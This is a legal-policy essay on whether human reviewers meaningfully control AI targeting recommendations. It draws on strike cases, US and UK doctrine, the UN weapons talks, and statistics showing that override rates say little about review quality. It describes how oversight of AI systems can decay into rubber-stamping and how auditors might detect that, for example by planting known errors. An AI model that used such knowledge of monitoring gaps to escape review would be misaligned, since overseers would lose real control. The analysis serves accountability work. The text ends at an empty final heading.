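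People can be harder to assess than buildings. A civilian loses protection only while taking a direct part in hostilities, and Villar stresses that this judgment depends on what the person is doing at the time. A profile based on months of phone records may show that a man once carried ammunition, but not that he is doing so today. Current conduct matters less for members of an armed group with a continuous combat role, whom the Red Cross considers targetable for as long as they keep that role. The officer would need to know which kind of case she has, and she could not learn that from a single score.

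A recommendation can support a reasonable belief if the officer using it has grounds to trust it on the point that makes the target lawful. The law sets no minimum percentage of certainty. If the officer has time for a ten-second check that would resolve a remaining doubt, skipping it would be unreasonable even if the system's score were very high.

### Can software judge proportionality?

Software can estimate how many civilians a strike might kill. Suppose the officer sees an estimate of four expected deaths. This could mean that four people live next door and will almost certainly die, or that there is a one-in-ten chance that forty wedding guests will be in the hall across the street. In the second case she could wait until the guests have gone home, but she would need to see what the estimate was based on to know that.

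The other side of the comparison, military advantage, has no natural unit. A programmer could give a command post a value of 50 and a lookout a value of 2, then make the system reject any strike whose expected civilian deaths exceed a set fraction of the target's value. The system would be consistent, but it would only be applying the programmer's earlier judgement, possibly made months before the strike and without knowing what the enemy would be doing at the time.

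American forces used to require more senior approval for strikes expected to kill more than a set number of civilians. That number determined who could approve a strike, but a strike below it can still be disproportionate if the target is trivial. A strike within the reported Israeli limit of about 15 civilians for a low-level militant in Gaza can also be disproportionate.

The officer may also know too little about the purpose of a strike to judge it. Quéguiner gives the example of an army that wants to destroy every bridge over a river to stop an enemy advance. A pilot attacking one bridge might think the civilian harm excessive because destroying that bridge alone achieves little, but the harm may be proportionate to the advantage of the whole operation. Some lawyers conclude that only the people who give the orders can be criminally responsible for disproportionate attacks of this kind.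 Quéguiner disagrees, arguing that a tank driver who sees a crowd of refugees under the bridge can't assume that the planners allowed for them, and must at least hold fire until they leave or his superiors confirm the order in light of what he saw.

### When a mistake becomes a crime

The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 30, a person must normally act with intent and knowledge. She intends a consequence if she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. In 2009, judges in the case of the Congolese politician Jean-Pierre Bemba held that this awareness must be close to certainty, so knowingly taking a risk is not enough. An honest mistake about the facts, even a careless one, is a defence if it means she lacked the necessary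 intent or knowledge.

Article 85 of the Protocol uses the word "wilfully" instead. It makes a wilful attack on civilians a grave breach, and so a war crime, if it causes death or serious injury. The Red Cross commentary on the Protocol interprets "wilfully" to include recklessness, meaning that a person foresees a possible result and accepts it, but not ordinary negligence. The Yugoslavia tribunal adopted that reading in Galić's case, which concerned the shelling and sniping of civilians in Sarajevo. Including recklessness matters for a person with a veto, because someone who approves a doubtful recommendation will more often be taking a risk than trying to kill civilians. The UN mission that investigated Minab called the strike a war crime partly because it thought the United States had acted recklessly. Recklessness would not be enough under the narrower reading of the Rome Statute.

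Prosecuting an officer on the loop is also difficult because her wrong is a failure to act. Article 86 of the Protocol requires states to suppress breaches that result from failing to perform a duty to act, which includes the duty to cancel an attack. The Rome Statute covers commanders who fail to control their subordinates, but its drafters dropped a proposed general provision on omissions. Lawyers therefore dispute whether the court could convict an ordinary supervisor for not aborting a strike. A prosecutor would also have to prove that the supervisor had the required state of mind and that an abort would have worked. Bo expects omissions to become more important as people move from conducting attacks to supervising them.

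Under the Rome Statute, the officer could rely on an order as a defence only if she was legally obliged to obey it, she did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. An order to bomb a building that everyone in the room knew to be a working clinic would be manifestly unlawful. Her commander's instruction to keep up the pace would not help her much either, since it is not an order to approve any particular strike.

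American military law can punish carelessness that falls well short of a war crime. Under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, service members commit dereliction of duty if they knew or should have known about a duty and, wilfully or through neglect or culpable inefficiency, failed to perform it. A person who tried but lacked the ability is not guilty. Neglect that causes a death carries up to 18 months' confinement. An officer instructed to open every record could therefore be charged for never opening any, even if she believed that each target was lawful.

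### Heller, Bo and the accountability gap

Because the law excuses honest mistakes, some lawyers fear that AI will leave more deaths for which nobody is criminally responsible. Heller, a professor of international law, rejects this as an argument against autonomous weapons. In a 2023 article, he compares such a weapon's errors with two cases involving human soldiers. One soldier attacks a vehicle that he honestly but wrongly believes is an enemy tank, and another fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. Neither has committed a war crime. Heller concludes that the gap in criminal responsibility created by AI is a concern only if it is larger than the existing gap with human soldiers.

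Heller (2023) doubts that, in the long run, machines will cause more deaths for which nobody is accountable than human soldiers do. He argues that critics compare machines with an idealised soldier who sees accurately and never panics, whereas real soldiers suffer from bias, fear and fatigue. If machines eventually misidentify fewer targets, there will be fewer such deaths.

Bo replies that the existing gap is not inevitable, so armies should not use it as a benchmark. She cites Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan, who describe how everyone involved in a strike can blame someone else. The commander can point to the casualty estimate, and the person who made the estimate can point to pressure from the commander. AI adds more people and more excuses. Bo also thinks that counting human errors against machine errors is misleading, because most military AI works with people. She uses the term "forced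 error" for a mistake that a person makes but that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. If the officer could not have discovered that the record was old, her approval was arguably a forced error.

In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) accepts that machines may need decades to match soldiers in close urban fighting, and may never do so. He expects them to do better sooner in the air and at sea, and puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use them. He also argues that soldiers can follow much of the law because it depends on visible facts, such as whether a soldier is in uniform or has raised his hands. He concedes that some cases need human judgement, such as two boys playing with toy guns.

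Heller and Bo are partly measuring different things. Suppose soldiers working alone make 20 mistaken strikes in 1,000, and 4 of these are reckless enough to convict somebody. With AI, there are 10 mistaken strikes, but responsibility is so dispersed that nobody can be convicted for any of them. The number of mistakes without a conviction has fallen from 16 to 10, which supports Heller, but their share of all mistakes has risen from 80 to 100 per cent, which supports Bo. If those are its only options, an army should prefer to use AI, because fewer people die. But using the software doesn't require the army to accept the loss of accountability, and Heller's argument is no reason to stop trying to find out who was at fault.

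His comparison also works less well for the clinic than for a misread tank. The fault was in the record that people gave the software, so better image recognition would not have corrected it. A human planner using the same record could have made the same mistake. In such a case, an army can't claim that AI has reduced its errors unless it shows that someone is checking the records.

### The officer in three states of mind

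Suppose first that the officer has no doubt that the building is a command post, and nothing on her screen suggests otherwise. She does not intend to attack a clinic, so she has not committed a war crime under either treaty. If she could have opened the record but didn't, she may have breached the duty to verify, and an American court-martial could consider dereliction. If she had no way to check, the people who designed the process are responsible for any breach.

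Now suppose she notices that the record is nine years old, thinks there is perhaps a one-in-five chance that the building is no longer military, and approves the strike without looking further. She should have checked or refused. The Rome Statute probably does not make her a war criminal, because she did not know that she was attacking a civilian building. But if "wilfully" includes recklessness, a prosecutor could argue that she foresaw the danger and accepted it. Her defence would be that a four-in-five chance that the building was military is a reasonable basis for a strike. That defence is weak if she could have checked quickly, and stronger if troops were under fire from the building at the time.

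In the last version she has strong doubt. She sees ambulances and a roof marked with a red crescent, and believes the building is probably a clinic. Approving the strike would clearly be unlawful, and reckless if not worse. Under the Rome Statute, the outcome would depend on whether judges inferred from what she saw that she knew it was a clinic. A claim that the enemy was using the clinic would not automatically justify the strike, since a medical unit normally loses its protection only after the enemy has ignored a warning.

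| | No doubt | Some doubt | Strong doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her duty | Make the checks that are feasible | Find out more or refuse | Refuse or abort |
| War crime under the Rome Statute | No | Probably not | Yes, if judges find that she knew |
| War crime if recklessness is enough | No | Possibly | Yes |
| Dereliction under US law | If she neglected a required check | Likely | Yes |

The law could therefore be more lenient toward a reviewer who never opens the records than toward one who opens them and notices something odd. An officer who understood this might avoid opening records, because ignorance would protect her from the most serious charge. The threat of a charge for dereliction of duty partly corrects this incentive, but only if her instructions clearly required her to look and her superiors are willing to charge her.

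### Kunduz, 2015

Practice after mistaken strikes without AI suggests that they often are not. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz and killed 42 people. According to the US military's investigation, the crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. They had taken off early without a full briefing, and the aircraft's data link failed. When they entered the coordinates, the targeting system pointed to an open field, so they chose the nearest large building that matched the description they had received. The system later pointed to the correct building, but they kept the hospital as their target.

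Headquarters had a chance to stop the attack. The crew sent it the hospital's coordinates about a minute before firing, but staff there did not notice that they matched an entry on their list of protected sites. MSF telephoned about twelve minutes after the attack began. Headquarters took another seventeen minutes to realise the mistake, and by then the aircraft had stopped firing.

The military disciplined 16 people, including a general, with measures that included reprimands, counselling and removal from command. Nobody faced criminal charges. Investigators found that some personnel had violated the law of war and the rules of engagement. General Joseph Votel, who announced the findings, said the strike was not a war crime because nobody had intended to hit a hospital. His reasoning follows the narrow view of intent, but it doesn't explain why nobody was charged with dereliction, which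 requires no such intent. MSF asked for an inquiry by the fact-finding commission established by Article 90 of the Protocol, but the commission needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan and did not get it.

### Kabul, 2021

On 29 August 2021, during the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a US drone strike killed an aid worker, Zemari Ahmadi, and nine members of his family, seven of them children. A suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and many Afghans at the airport three days earlier, and the US military expected another attack. Its personnel followed Ahmadi's white Toyota for about eight hours and mistook his errands for preparations for a bombing.

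The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, blamed confirmation bias and poor communication. He found that video showed a child at the site about two minutes before the strike, but thought the child was easy to miss in real time. He concluded that the strike was an honest mistake and did not violate the law of war. The Pentagon announced in December that nobody would be punished.

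Eight hours of surveillance did not protect Ahmadi, because the people watching interpreted what they saw in light of what they already believed. A longer review would help the reviewing officer only if she used it to look for evidence against the recommendation.

### Why some people face charges

The armed forces have sometimes prosecuted airmen for mistaken strikes. In April 2002 an American pilot, Major Harry Schmidt, bombed Canadian soldiers on a training exercise near Kandahar, killing four. He had seen gunfire and believed he was under attack, but a controller had told him to hold fire. The Air Force charged him with involuntary manslaughter, assault and dereliction of duty. It later dropped the more serious charges, and a general found him guilty of dereliction in a disciplinary hearing, reprimanded him and fined him about $5,700.

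Schmidt did not know that he was attacking allies, and the crew at Kunduz did not know that they were firing on a hospital. The clearest difference is that Schmidt had disregarded a direct instruction. The identity of his victims may also have mattered, since an allied government was demanding answers. At Kunduz, investigators found breaches of procedure and the military imposed lesser penalties. In Kabul, Said found no violation of the law, and nobody was punished.

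These are only three cases, but they suggest that an officer's legal risk depends heavily on the procedure she works under. If the procedure required her to check the date of every record and she did not, her position would resemble that of the personnel at Kunduz. If it allowed her to approve a strike in ninety seconds without seeing the date, she could follow it exactly, kill the same patients, and expect to be treated like the personnel in Kabul.

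## Does a veto that is almost never used count as human control in law?

A veto remains legally valid however rarely its holder uses it, and none of the main military policies on AI requires people to reject a minimum share of a system's recommendations. A headquarters whose reviewers approved every strike last year could therefore claim that people were in control. That claim is true only if the reviewers would have stopped a wrongful strike, and few of the rules require anyone to check whether they would have.

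### The American directive

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate". American diplomats told the UN expert group in 2018 that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgement does not require manual control. On that reading, a commander who decides where and when to use a weapon may exercise enough judgement without approving any particular target.

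The directive mainly concerns what a weapon allows people to do. It classes a weapon as autonomous if it can select and engage targets without further input, even if an operator can override it. An abort key therefore doesn't change the weapon's category, however often the operator uses it.

A semi-autonomous weapon is one meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. Such weapons are exempt from the review by senior officials that most autonomous weapons must pass, so the meaning of "selected" matters. If an officer can select a target by approving the software's proposal after two seconds, a cursory approval is enough to avoid that review. The directive requires training, realistic testing, controls that operators can understand, and appropriate care by operators, but it doesn't specify how much time or information an approval needs.

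Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the directive omits decision support systems because of a mistaken presumption that such software preserves human judgement. They want the Pentagon to extend the directive to these systems, require careful human review of each AI-generated target at every stage of targeting, and keep logs that an auditor can read. Applying the phrase "appropriate levels" to this software would achieve little by itself, since an army could call ninety seconds of review appropriate. The logs would matter more because auditors could use them to check what reviewers did in that time.

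The directive may soon change. A presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. In July 2026, Tan called for updating the definitions in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

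### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The same Bloomberg report describes a change to the doctrine on how American forces choose targets. The Pentagon approved the new version in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg's reporters reviewed the document, which is unclassified but not public. A new chapter on the future of targeting envisages a move from current systems, "in which a human initiates actions", to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

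This would move people from "in the loop" to "on the loop". The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. Both statements can be true, because the chapter describes a possible future and the Pentagon was describing the present. How much the Pentagon's statement covers also depends on which decisions it considers critical.

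The doctrine also warns the military against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for obeying the law of war whatever tool they use. But NDTV reports that the doctrine calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on AI-enhanced decisions without supplying any.

Moving from approving strikes to monitoring them would also change what an unused veto can prove. A reviewer in the loop who never rejects a strike still leaves an approval with her name and the time on each one, while the record of a supervisor on the loop who never aborts a strike may look the same whether she studied every strike or left the room. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that even human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Monitoring would provide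 less evidence of control than approval does.

### Britain

In its 2022 policy on AI, Britain's Ministry of Defence opposes weapons that would operate without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle" and requires a clearly defined means of human control. Under the policy, people can exercise control by setting a system's limits in advance and need not watch it in real time. In 2024, a ministry directive, JSP 936, turned the policy's principles into internal rules for AI projects.

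"Meaningful" seems to be a stricter standard than "appropriate", since a person who approves everything unread is involved only in name. But the policy gives no test for what counts as meaningful, and the army wants faster targeting. British forces tested a prototype digital targeting system, Project ASGARD, during a NATO exercise in Estonia in 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) notes that the system's promoters said it cut the targeting cycle from hours or days to minutes. The time saved might come from faster data links, which would leave reviewers as much time as before, or from shorter reviews.

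*Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026) raises concerns about human control in Britain's plans and about the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. An army that doesn't record whom its strikes kill can't know which approvals were mistakes, so it can't judge how well its reviewers perform.

### The UN negotiations

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts particular arms. On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements for a possible instrument. Its report describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system".

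In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari compares this wording with earlier drafts, which required the technology to be "functionally integrated" with the weapon. That would have excluded, for example, a weather station that helps a missile battery but isn't needed for it to fire. The final text requires only that the parts operate together. Sari thinks a loose network of sensors and analytical software might now qualify, and that its components could change from one strike to the next.

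Because of the word "capable", the description covers a weapon with an abort key however attentive its supervisor is, since the weapon can kill without intervention if nobody presses the key. But if the weapon can't fire until an officer approves, her approval seems to count as intervention, even if she approves everything. A network that includes targeting software could then stay outside the description just because an officer has to press a key before it fires.

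Negotiators addressed this loophole in a July 2024 draft, which also covered weapons that need "only nominal human input after activation". The campaign group Article 36 (2024) supported the clause as a guard against bad-faith interpretations. The 2026 description omits those words.

Negotiators also had to decide whether control must come at the last moment. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records a question from the talks about whether people can exercise judgement and control indirectly, before the system selects a target. If they can, a weapon could meet a requirement for human control without giving anyone a veto over individual strikes.

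Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) welcomed the final report's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. But it said that states including Russia and the United States had weakened the text, and that the final version no longer mentions predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. The loss of traceability matters most for a rarely used veto, because without a record that connects a strike to what the reviewer saw and did, an investigator can't tell whether the reviewer considered the strike or approved it out of habit.

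The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November. States agreed to spend two years developing an instrument but left open whether it will be binding, and the elements agreed so far are not. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a treaty. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the UN disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible.

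### Nuclear weapons

States have made their clearest promises about human control over the use of nuclear weapons, where they have the least experience of exercising it. The 2022 US Nuclear Posture Review committed the United States to keeping a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. These commitments are political, and none came with a way to verify compliance.

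The word "informing" is important because it covers work like Stanislav Petrov's. A promise that covered only the launch order would still let software report an attack and leave a president a few minutes to decide whether to believe it. Congress was more specific about the final step. Its defence act for 2025 made it US policy that AI should not compromise the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision, so nothing is launched if the president does nothing.

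An override rate would be almost useless for measuring a president's control over nuclear weapons. A president may never face a warning of attack, and one who received a single warning and dismissed it as a false alarm would have an override rate of 100 per cent. No president has ordered a nuclear strike since 1945, but nobody thinks presidents have lost control of the weapons as a result.

### Does disuse end a power?

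Civilian law offers several comparisons, though none of them governs a military strike. In Britain, a bill passed by Parliament needs the monarch's assent to become law. The last monarch to refuse was Queen Anne, who followed her ministers' advice in 1708 and rejected a bill to arm a militia in Scotland. The monarch still has the legal power to refuse, but by constitutional convention now gives assent.

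English courts do not treat a law as repealed merely because nobody has used it for a long time. In 1818, Abraham Thornton claimed an ancient right to trial by combat after a dead woman's brother accused him of murdering her. The judges held that the right still existed, the brother declined to fight, and Thornton went free. Parliament abolished the procedure the following year. Scottish courts are more willing to treat very old statutes as obsolete, but they generally look for a contrary practice as well as disuse.

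The officer likewise still has her veto after a year without a rejection. If her headquarters comes to treat approval as her duty, however, she may lose the power in practice while still holding it in law, much as the monarch has. The monarch deliberately refrains from using the veto because elected politicians are supposed to decide which bills become law. But the officer has a duty to reject an unlawful strike, so a custom of always approving would defeat the purpose of her post.

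### Surrendering a decision to someone else

English administrative law comes closer to her situation. When Parliament gives a decision to an official, that official must make it personally. In a 1970 case, a company called Lavender (no connection to Israel's targeting software) wanted permission to dig gravel on farmland. The housing minister had a policy of refusing such applications unless the agriculture minister withdrew his objection. The court quashed the refusal because the housing minister had in effect handed the decision to his colleague.

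Officials may lawfully follow a policy in nearly every case. For example, British Oxygen spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders and applied for a government grant. The ministry refused because its policy excluded items that cost less than £25 each, and a cylinder cost about £20. The House of Lords upheld the refusal and held that an authority may have a firm policy, provided that it is willing to listen to anyone with something new to say.

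Under this test, the officer could follow a reliable system 999 times in 1,000 if she remained open to evidence against it. The test would count against her if she had decided in advance to approve whatever the system proposed, even if every target turned out to be lawful. This is a better test than counting vetoes because it depends on what would have changed her mind.

The remedy in the gravel case doesn't carry over to military strikes. A court can send the application back to the minister, but it can't undo a strike, and the people in the clinic can't put anything new to the officer beforehand. Armies also depend on subordinates accepting their superiors' decisions. It is improper for a minister to let a colleague dictate a decision, but not for an officer to attack a lawful target because a general ordered it.

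### When a score is the decision

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. European regulators have said that an organisation can't avoid the rule by adding a token human reviewer. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. If she routinely applies the system's output without any real influence on the outcome, the decision still counts as automated.

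The EU's Court of Justice went further in 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a score estimating how likely she was to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only provided information and that the bank decided. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency could say it had made no decision, while the bank might be unable to explain the score.

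By this reasoning, if officers rely heavily on a targeting system's score, the system could be making the decision, whoever gives the final approval. That would draw attention to the people who chose the score's threshold. The nearest military equivalent is only a proposal from Human Rights Watch, which wants states to ensure that decisions about life and death are not "de facto automated" and argues that real judgement requires training, information, time and suitable procedures.

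Part of the SCHUFA reasoning doesn't fit targeting. The court asked how heavily the bank relied on the score. Even a perfectly accurate score that every lender follows would trigger Article 22, because the article is partly meant to let people contest decisions about themselves. The law of war aims mainly to prevent attacks on the wrong people and objects, so an officer who checks each target carefully and always agrees with the system has done her job, even if her record of agreement resembles the bank's.

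Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing high-risk systems be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, two competent people must, with some exceptions, separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. The officer would not meet these standards for an overseer if her screen hid what she needed to know, however many strikes she rejected.

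The act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble gives as one reason that public international law is the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. International law regulates the attack, and its duty to verify targets applies to this officer. But states have not yet agreed on a binding equivalent of Article 14, so the law may guarantee effective human oversight more firmly for face matches than for bombing targets.

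### Why the override rate proves little

A legal test that looked only at how often people use a veto would not measure how well their vetoes stop wrongful strikes. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 strikes, of which 50 are wrongful. One reviewer examines the recommendations and vetoes 80, including 30 of the wrongful ones. Another vetoes 80 at random and stops about 4 wrongful strikes, because 5 per cent of all the recommendations are wrongful.

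| | Attentive reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 8% | 8% |
| Wrong recommendations vetoed | 30 of 50 | About 4 of 50 |
| Sound recommendations vetoed | 50 of 950 | About 76 of 950 |
| Wrongful strikes approved | 20 | About 46 |

The attentive reviewer rejects 60 per cent of the wrong recommendations and about 5 per cent of the sound ones. The random reviewer rejects about 8 per cent of each. The difference between a reviewer's two rejection rates shows whether they can tell wrong recommendations from sound ones, but the override rate does not show this difference. A commander who demanded a higher override rate might get only more random vetoes.

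A veto rate of zero is just as ambiguous. Suppose a system makes one mistake in 10,000 recommendations, and its reviewer catches 60 per cent of mistakes and never rejects a sound target. There is about a 94 per cent chance that she will veto nothing in 1,000 recommendations. A reviewer who approves everything is certain to veto nothing. Because 1,000 recommendations without a veto are almost equally likely under either reviewer, an investigator can learn very little from that record about which kind of reviewer produced it.

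The veto rate is more useful if someone has independently measured the system's errors. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, a reviewer who catches 60 per cent of errors will almost certainly veto at least one recommendation. Reviewers also can't catch more errors than the number of recommendations they veto. Yuval Abraham's sources reported that 10 per cent of Lavender's recommendations were wrong, a figure the Israeli military disputes. At that error rate, reviewers who reject 1 per cent of recommendations catch at most a tenth of the errors.

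Even when a system is flawed, a low veto rate may reflect control exercised earlier. If analysts remove 48 of the 50 wrong recommendations before the list reaches the commander, he will have little left to reject. Analysts may also stop proposing the kinds of target he has rejected before, in which case his veto influences the list even though he seldom uses it. An investigator should therefore count rejections at every stage, including entries that staff delete without a formal veto.

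### Telling a good system from a rubber stamp

The most direct evidence comes from checking a random sample of recommendations, both approved and rejected, against what investigators later learn about the targets. In a sample of 200 from the system with 50 errors in 1,000, about 10 would be wrong. The attentive reviewer would have stopped about 6 of them, and the random reviewer probably one or none. The checkers should not know what the reviewer decided, since an approval might persuade them that the target was sound. They also need sources beyond the file the reviewer used, or they will repeat any mistakes in it.

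Logs can also show whether reviewers opened the underlying images, whether they spent longer on doubtful targets, and whether their written reasons refer to facts about the building or repeat the system's summary. Long viewing times prove little by themselves, because a reviewer can leave a file open while she talks to a colleague. If a superior reversed most past vetoes within minutes, or moved the people who made them to other posts, the current reviewers may have stopped objecting for reasons unrelated to the quality of the targets.

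Investigators could also show reviewers two versions of a file that differ in one fact that should matter, such as the date of a record or the presence of ambulances. If reviewers approve both versions equally often, their approval doesn't depend on that fact. This test is close to the question in the British Oxygen case, which was whether anything new could change the decision.

Sampling works poorly when a system is very accurate. If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, a random sample of 200 has about an 82 per cent chance of containing no errors, and investigators would need to check about 30,000 to find 30. An army can learn much faster whether its reviewers are still paying attention by planting known errors among the recommendations.

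## When do commanders, states and companies answer for the decision?

Commanders, governments and companies, not the reviewing officer, chose the pace of forty recommendations an hour, the software, and the database that contained the outdated record. Each may have to answer for the strike on the clinic, but under different rules, some of which depend on what the officer did and knew.

### Command responsibility

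Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. After the Second World War, an American military commission sentenced General Tomoyuki Yamashita to death for atrocities by Japanese troops in the Philippines, although prosecutors had not proved that he ordered them. In 1998, in a case about the Čelebići prison camp, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia set out the doctrine's three modern elements. The superior must have had effective control over the subordinates, meaning the real ability to prevent or punish their crimes. He must have known, or had reason to know, that they were about to commit crimes or had done so. He must also have failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crimes or punish those who committed them.

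International courts apply different tests for what a commander must have known. The Yugoslavia tribunal held that a commander had "reason to know" of subordinates' crimes only if information available to him pointed to the risk. Under the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable if he "should have known" of the crimes in the circumstances, which may require him to seek out information. Civilian superiors, such as defence ministers, are liable under the statute only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them.

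A commander does not have to take every conceivable measure. In 2018 the International Criminal Court's appeal judges acquitted Jean-Pierre Bemba by three votes to two, partly because the trial judges had not properly considered what he could do from another country.

The doctrine fits the clinic case if the officer sees the red crescent on the roof and approves the strike anyway. If her commander learns of this and neither investigates nor reports it, he may be guilty too. The doctrine fits badly if she honestly believes the building is a command post, because she then commits no war crime and her commander has no crime to prevent or punish. In the case of the Bosnian commander Naser Orić, the tribunal's appeal judges held in 2008 that prosecutors must at least establish that a guilty subordinate existed, whether or not they have to identify that person.

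Command responsibility requires a subordinate to have committed a crime. A commander who rushes reviewers so much that they never notice anything wrong therefore reduces the number of crimes they can commit, and so his own liability. Treating the software as his subordinate would not solve this problem, because although he can switch it off, it has no intentions and so can't commit the required crime. Legislators could create a new offence of negligently supervising a targeting system.

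### Pace, thresholds and staffing

A commander can also be liable for his own actions. If he orders reviewers to approve every target above a certain score, he is arguably one of the people who "decide upon an attack", and so has his own duty to take feasible precautions. If he imposed the ninety-second limit, he can't use it as an excuse. Human Rights Watch applies the same reasoning to an army that shortens its own checks by choosing an AI-enabled method.

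The effect of lowering a threshold can be easy to misjudge. Suppose that 800 people score above 90 and that 40 of them, or 5 per cent, are civilians. If a commander lowers the threshold to 80, he adds another 200 people, of whom 60 are civilians. The error rate for the whole list rises from 5 to 10 per cent, which may look tolerable, but 30 per cent of the people he added are civilians. He should have to justify the 30 per cent figure, because his decision put those people on the list.

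Proving a war crime would still be difficult. If 1 per cent of approved strikes hit the wrong target, the commander can be practically certain that some of the next 1,000 strikes will too, although any given strike is very likely to be sound. Knowing that a campaign will include mistakes is not the same as directing an attack against civilians. If it were, nearly every commander of a long air campaign would be a war criminal. The case against him is stronger if he knew of a specific fault, such as a batch of records that nobody had checked for years, and if recklessness is enough for guilt.

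The commander may not have chosen the staffing either. A political decision such as Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's cuts to the civilian harm teams can make mistakes more likely across a whole campaign, but it is hard to prosecute because it is so remote from any one strike.

### When the state owes reparation

State responsibility avoids much of this difficulty. Under the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state commits a wrongful act if conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Soldiers are organs of the state, so their official conduct counts as the state's own even if they exceed their authority or disobey instructions. The officer, the clerk and the commander all act for the same state, so the families would not need to show which of them was most at fault.

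A state can therefore owe reparation even when no individual is guilty. The clerk, the analyst and the officer may each have an excuse, but the army as a whole could have verified the target and did not. Reparation can include restoring what was lost, paying compensation and apologising. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for killings and other harm during Uganda's military intervention there. The court had already held that Uganda was responsible for its soldiers' conduct whether or not they had followed orders.

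The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade closely resembles the clinic case. On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft mistakenly hit the embassy and killed three people. The CIA had proposed the target because it believed the building was a Yugoslav military procurement agency, and American databases still listed the embassy at an address it had left in 1996. A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor thought that the aircrew was not responsible, because it had received the wrong target, and that senior leaders should not face charges, because another agency had given them wrong information. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six other employees. The United States paid $4.5 million for the dead and injured and $28 million for the building.

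Most victims lack China's power to press a claim. Individuals usually depend on their own government to take up their case. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italian courts could not hear suits against Germany over its forces' conduct in the Second World War. States often prefer to make payments without admitting liability. After its attack on the hospital in Kunduz, the United States paid a standard $6,000 for a death and $3,000 for an injury.

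State responsibility also requires a breach, and lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake counts as one. If it doesn't, a state whose army took every feasible precaution would owe the victims' families nothing.

### Reviews before a weapon enters service

A state has duties before anyone uses a new system. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. It does not require them to publish the result. The United States is not a party but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Walker-Munro and Assaad warn that armed forces that deliberately deploy human-machine teams without regulation may expose themselves to liability, and cite Article 36 as an example.

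It is less clear whether a decision support system needs such a review. A digital map isn't a weapon, but software that determines which people appear on a strike list could reasonably count as part of a method of warfare. If it does, the reviewers would need to know how the software performs with real users at the pace the army intends, and to repeat the review when an update changes its behaviour.

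Testing gives them only part of the answer. Human Rights Watch points out that formal verification methods are hard to apply to AI, so engineers rely mainly on simulations and operational trials. It also says that withdrawing a system after it fails is an inadequate safeguard, because by then the army has tested it on real people. Even a thorough review could have approved the software in the clinic case, because the fault was in a record that somebody might have loaded years after the review.

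### War torts

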